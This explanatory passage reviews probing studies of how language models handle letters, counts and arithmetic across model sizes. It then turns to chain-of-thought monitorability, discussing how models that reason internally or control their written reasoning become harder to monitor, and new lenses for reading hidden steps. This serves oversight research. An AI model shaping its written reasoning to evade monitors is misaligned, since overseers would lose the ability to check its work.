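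Old spelling failures are also useful for checking tools, because the researcher knows exactly which letters a word contains. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to read properties such as a word's last letter in 16 open models. They compared each probe with simple predictors given only facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contained.

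These controls changed several conclusions. A probe at the end of a sentence that asked nothing about the word seemed to recover much of the information about the word's last letter when compared with always guessing the most common answer. It recovered almost none when compared with the simple predictors. For letter counts, the researchers could get a meaningful result only after choosing words so that the count could not be predicted from length, repeated letters or the letter being counted. Datta and colleagues used probes to argue that models suppress correct counts, but their study had no such control tasks, which is a reason for caution about those probes.

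### Whether larger models fail for the same reasons

The main objection to studying old failures is that small models may fail for reasons that larger ones don't share. Acharya and colleagues found direct evidence of this. They first measured how well a probe could read a word's last letter from the word's own tokens in the sentence "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence." They then asked the model for the last letter and probed the position where it had to answer.

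All 16 models stored information about the last letter at the word itself, mostly in the original token vector, and larger models did not reliably store more. But the information at the answer position increased with model size, and the increase came entirely from the later layers. The table gives probe accuracy above the simple predictors, in percentage points.

| Model | At the word, no question | At the answer position, after the question |
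|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.7 | 25.7 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 34.4 | 43.4 |

In the smallest model, information about letters appeared to get lost between the word and the answer, but in Phi-4 the probe could read more of it at the answer position than at the word. A diagnosis based on one model size can therefore be wrong for another. The study did not change anything inside the models, so it can't show what the late layers do or whether the extra information improves the answers.

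Dai and Fan's results are more favourable to transfer. They probed six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, much larger than the ones Venkatesh and Datta studied. A linear readout gave the exact count 69 to 96% of the time in the early layers, but was 20 to 50 percentage points less accurate by the last layer. When a list was too long for a model, the early readout still rose with the true count in all six models, while the last-layer readout fell.

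Both small and larger models therefore show the same general pattern, in which a readable count does not reach the output. It is less certain where the fault occurs. Changing the count direction at the final token almost never changed the answer, but shifting it across the positions of the items, about halfway through the network, changed the answer in three of the six models. The late part of the network that carried the answer in counting also carried it when a model copied or looked up a number, so it was not specific to counting.

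Evidence for the other failures is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues found the same late, weak signals to abstain in ten models from five families, and their abstention policy also improved decisions in models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. In multiplication, by contrast, the parity pattern in Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits did not appear in Llama's. Llama reads up to three digits as one token, so Bolton and colleagues put spaces between the digits to test whether this was the cause, but the pattern still did not appear. However, Llama got only a quarter of the problems right, so its errors may have been too close to guesses to show a pattern.

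An explanation based on training should carry over to newer models better than one based on particular components, as long as developers keep training models the same way. The proof by Ma and colleagues about reversed facts covers only a one-layer model, but it is consistent with the trouble GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had with such facts. A circuit found for a reversed fact in one small model would be a less reliable basis for predictions about GPT-5 or Gemini 3.

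### More reasoning without written steps

Written reasoning has hidden some old failures, but models may come to rely on it less. Lindsey reports improved unwritten reasoning in Claude Mythos 5.2, which suggests such a shift. The finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor is weaker evidence, because written reasoning can become less informative either when a model reasons more internally or when it has more control over what it writes.

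OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied these two possibilities separately. Base models that predicted text better also reasoned better without written steps, as did models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

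If so, failures within a single pass through the network will matter more. A model that computes a sum internally may be unable to check it, like the small models that missed repeated arithmetic mistakes. Someone reading its written reasoning would not see the error either. Better unwritten reasoning should also make many of these failures rarer, so researchers will need harder problems than counting the r's in "strawberry" to find a new model's limits.

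Researchers will also need to read the reasoning steps that models leave out of their output. Anthropic describes an internal workspace in which Claude holds thoughts that do not appear in its output. The Jacobian lens came from that research, and in October 2026 Anthropic presented an improved version, the J++ lens. It sorts a layer's vectors into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each, and combines the matrices using learned weights that mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. In tests that Anthropic calls preliminary, the new lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Old counting and arithmetic problems are good tests for such a lens because researchers know the correct intermediate values and can stop the model from writing them down.
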